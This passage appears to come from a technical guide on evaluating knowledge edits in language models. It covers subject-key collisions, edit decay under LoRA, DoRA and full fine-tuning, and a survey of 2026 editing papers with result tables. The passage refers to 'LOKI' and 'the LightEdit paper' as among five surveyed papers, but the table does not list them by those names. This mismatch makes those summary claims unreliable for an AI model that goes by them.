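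This probably happens because the key depends on the subject's name. Two edits about Darrieux have almost identical keys, so the later edit overwrites the earlier one's stored value. Duan and colleagues confirmed part of this on GPT-J. When two facts had the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. After a second edit to any subject, the tester should therefore repeat the first four checks for every earlier edit to that subject.

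#### After fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it. In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to the edits. They fine-tuned edited models on 170,000 common-sense questions, using LoRA, its variant DoRA, or ordinary training of all the weights. The table shows edit success on zsRE in percent.

| Model and edits | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | All weights |
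|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 1,000 with MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, 1,000 with AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1,000 with AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, 100 with MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 22.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 with AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Training all the weights barely affected the edits in GPT-J but removed about three quarters of them in Llama-2, so the only way to know whether an edit survived training is to test it again.

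The paper's examples include the Darrieux edit. In one case, the edited model answered "English" both before and after fine-tuning. In another, it answered "United States" after the edit and "English" only after fine-tuning. When fine-tuning undoes an edit, the old answer doesn't always return. After an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, fine-tuning changed the answer to London.

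Cheng and colleagues also count individual edits that stop working, which is the right thing to measure, but some of their values are impossible. For GPT-J with 1,000 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, they report that edit success falls from 100% to 99% with LoRA, which means about 1% of edits flipped to failure, but they put that figure at 8.1%.

They also report that fewer edits survive fine-tuning when the edited layers are frozen. Llama-2 kept 60.3% of its AlphaEdit edits that way, compared with 90.6% when every layer was trained. But in their main table, 90.6% is the figure for GPT-2 XL, and the figure for Llama-2 is 56.9%. If 56.9% is the right comparison, freezing made little difference.

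Editing can also make later fine-tuning less effective. In 122 of 144 cases, the edited and fine-tuned model did worse on the new tasks than a model that had only been fine-tuned. A tester who repeats the ability checks after fine-tuning should therefore compare the edited model with an unedited copy that was fine-tuned in the same way.

### What do method papers report in 2026?

Five papers from 2026 that propose editing methods show how far current practice is from such a battery. One of them, *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), describes an editor that changes a small set of interpretable features instead of a whole weight matrix. The table lists checks that each paper reports. All the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

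| Paper | Tests of the edit | Tests of side effects | Most edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KLOD* | Edit prompts and paraphrases, with teacher forcing and in free generation | Preservation, general capability | 3,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, *SCAN* | Edit prompts and paraphrases | Preservation, six general datasets including MMLU | 3,000 |
| Eskandar and colleagues | Edit prompts and paraphrases, perplexity of longer targets | Preservation | 1,000 |
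| *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* | Edit prompts and paraphrases, comparison with IKE | Preservation, four general benchmarks | 5,000 |
| Jung and colleagues | Edit prompts and paraphrases, with teacher forcing and in free generation; multiple-choice and multi-hop questions | Preservation, five general benchmarks | 5,000 |

All five papers report the three standard scores, and four also test general ability. Neither *LOKI* nor the LightEdit paper tests refusals or negated statements.

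Jung and colleagues come closest to running the battery's tests of the edit itself. They argue for free generation but also report teacher-forcing scores. On MQuAKE, AlphaEdit's edit success falls from 91.2% under teacher forcing to 60.4% under free generation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 98.6% to 20.1% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Shared software explains some of the uniformity. Jung and colleagues, Eskandar and colleagues and the LightEdit experiments all use EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit that implements many editors, including MEMIT, GRACE, WISE and AlphaEdit, with default settings. It also includes a version of zsRE with 163,196 training records, 1,037 records for editing and 19,086 for evaluation. For general benchmarks, Jung and colleagues and the LightEdit experiments used the Language Model Evaluation Harness. A tester can build much of the battery from these two tools, but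 has to write the contrast set for each edit.

Published scores can't replace a new test, even for the same method and nearly the same model. In Li and Chu's experiments, Llama-3-8B still scored 65.2% on MMLU after 5,000 AlphaEdit edits. In the LightEdit experiments, AlphaEdit reduced the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B from 68.1% to 36.6%.
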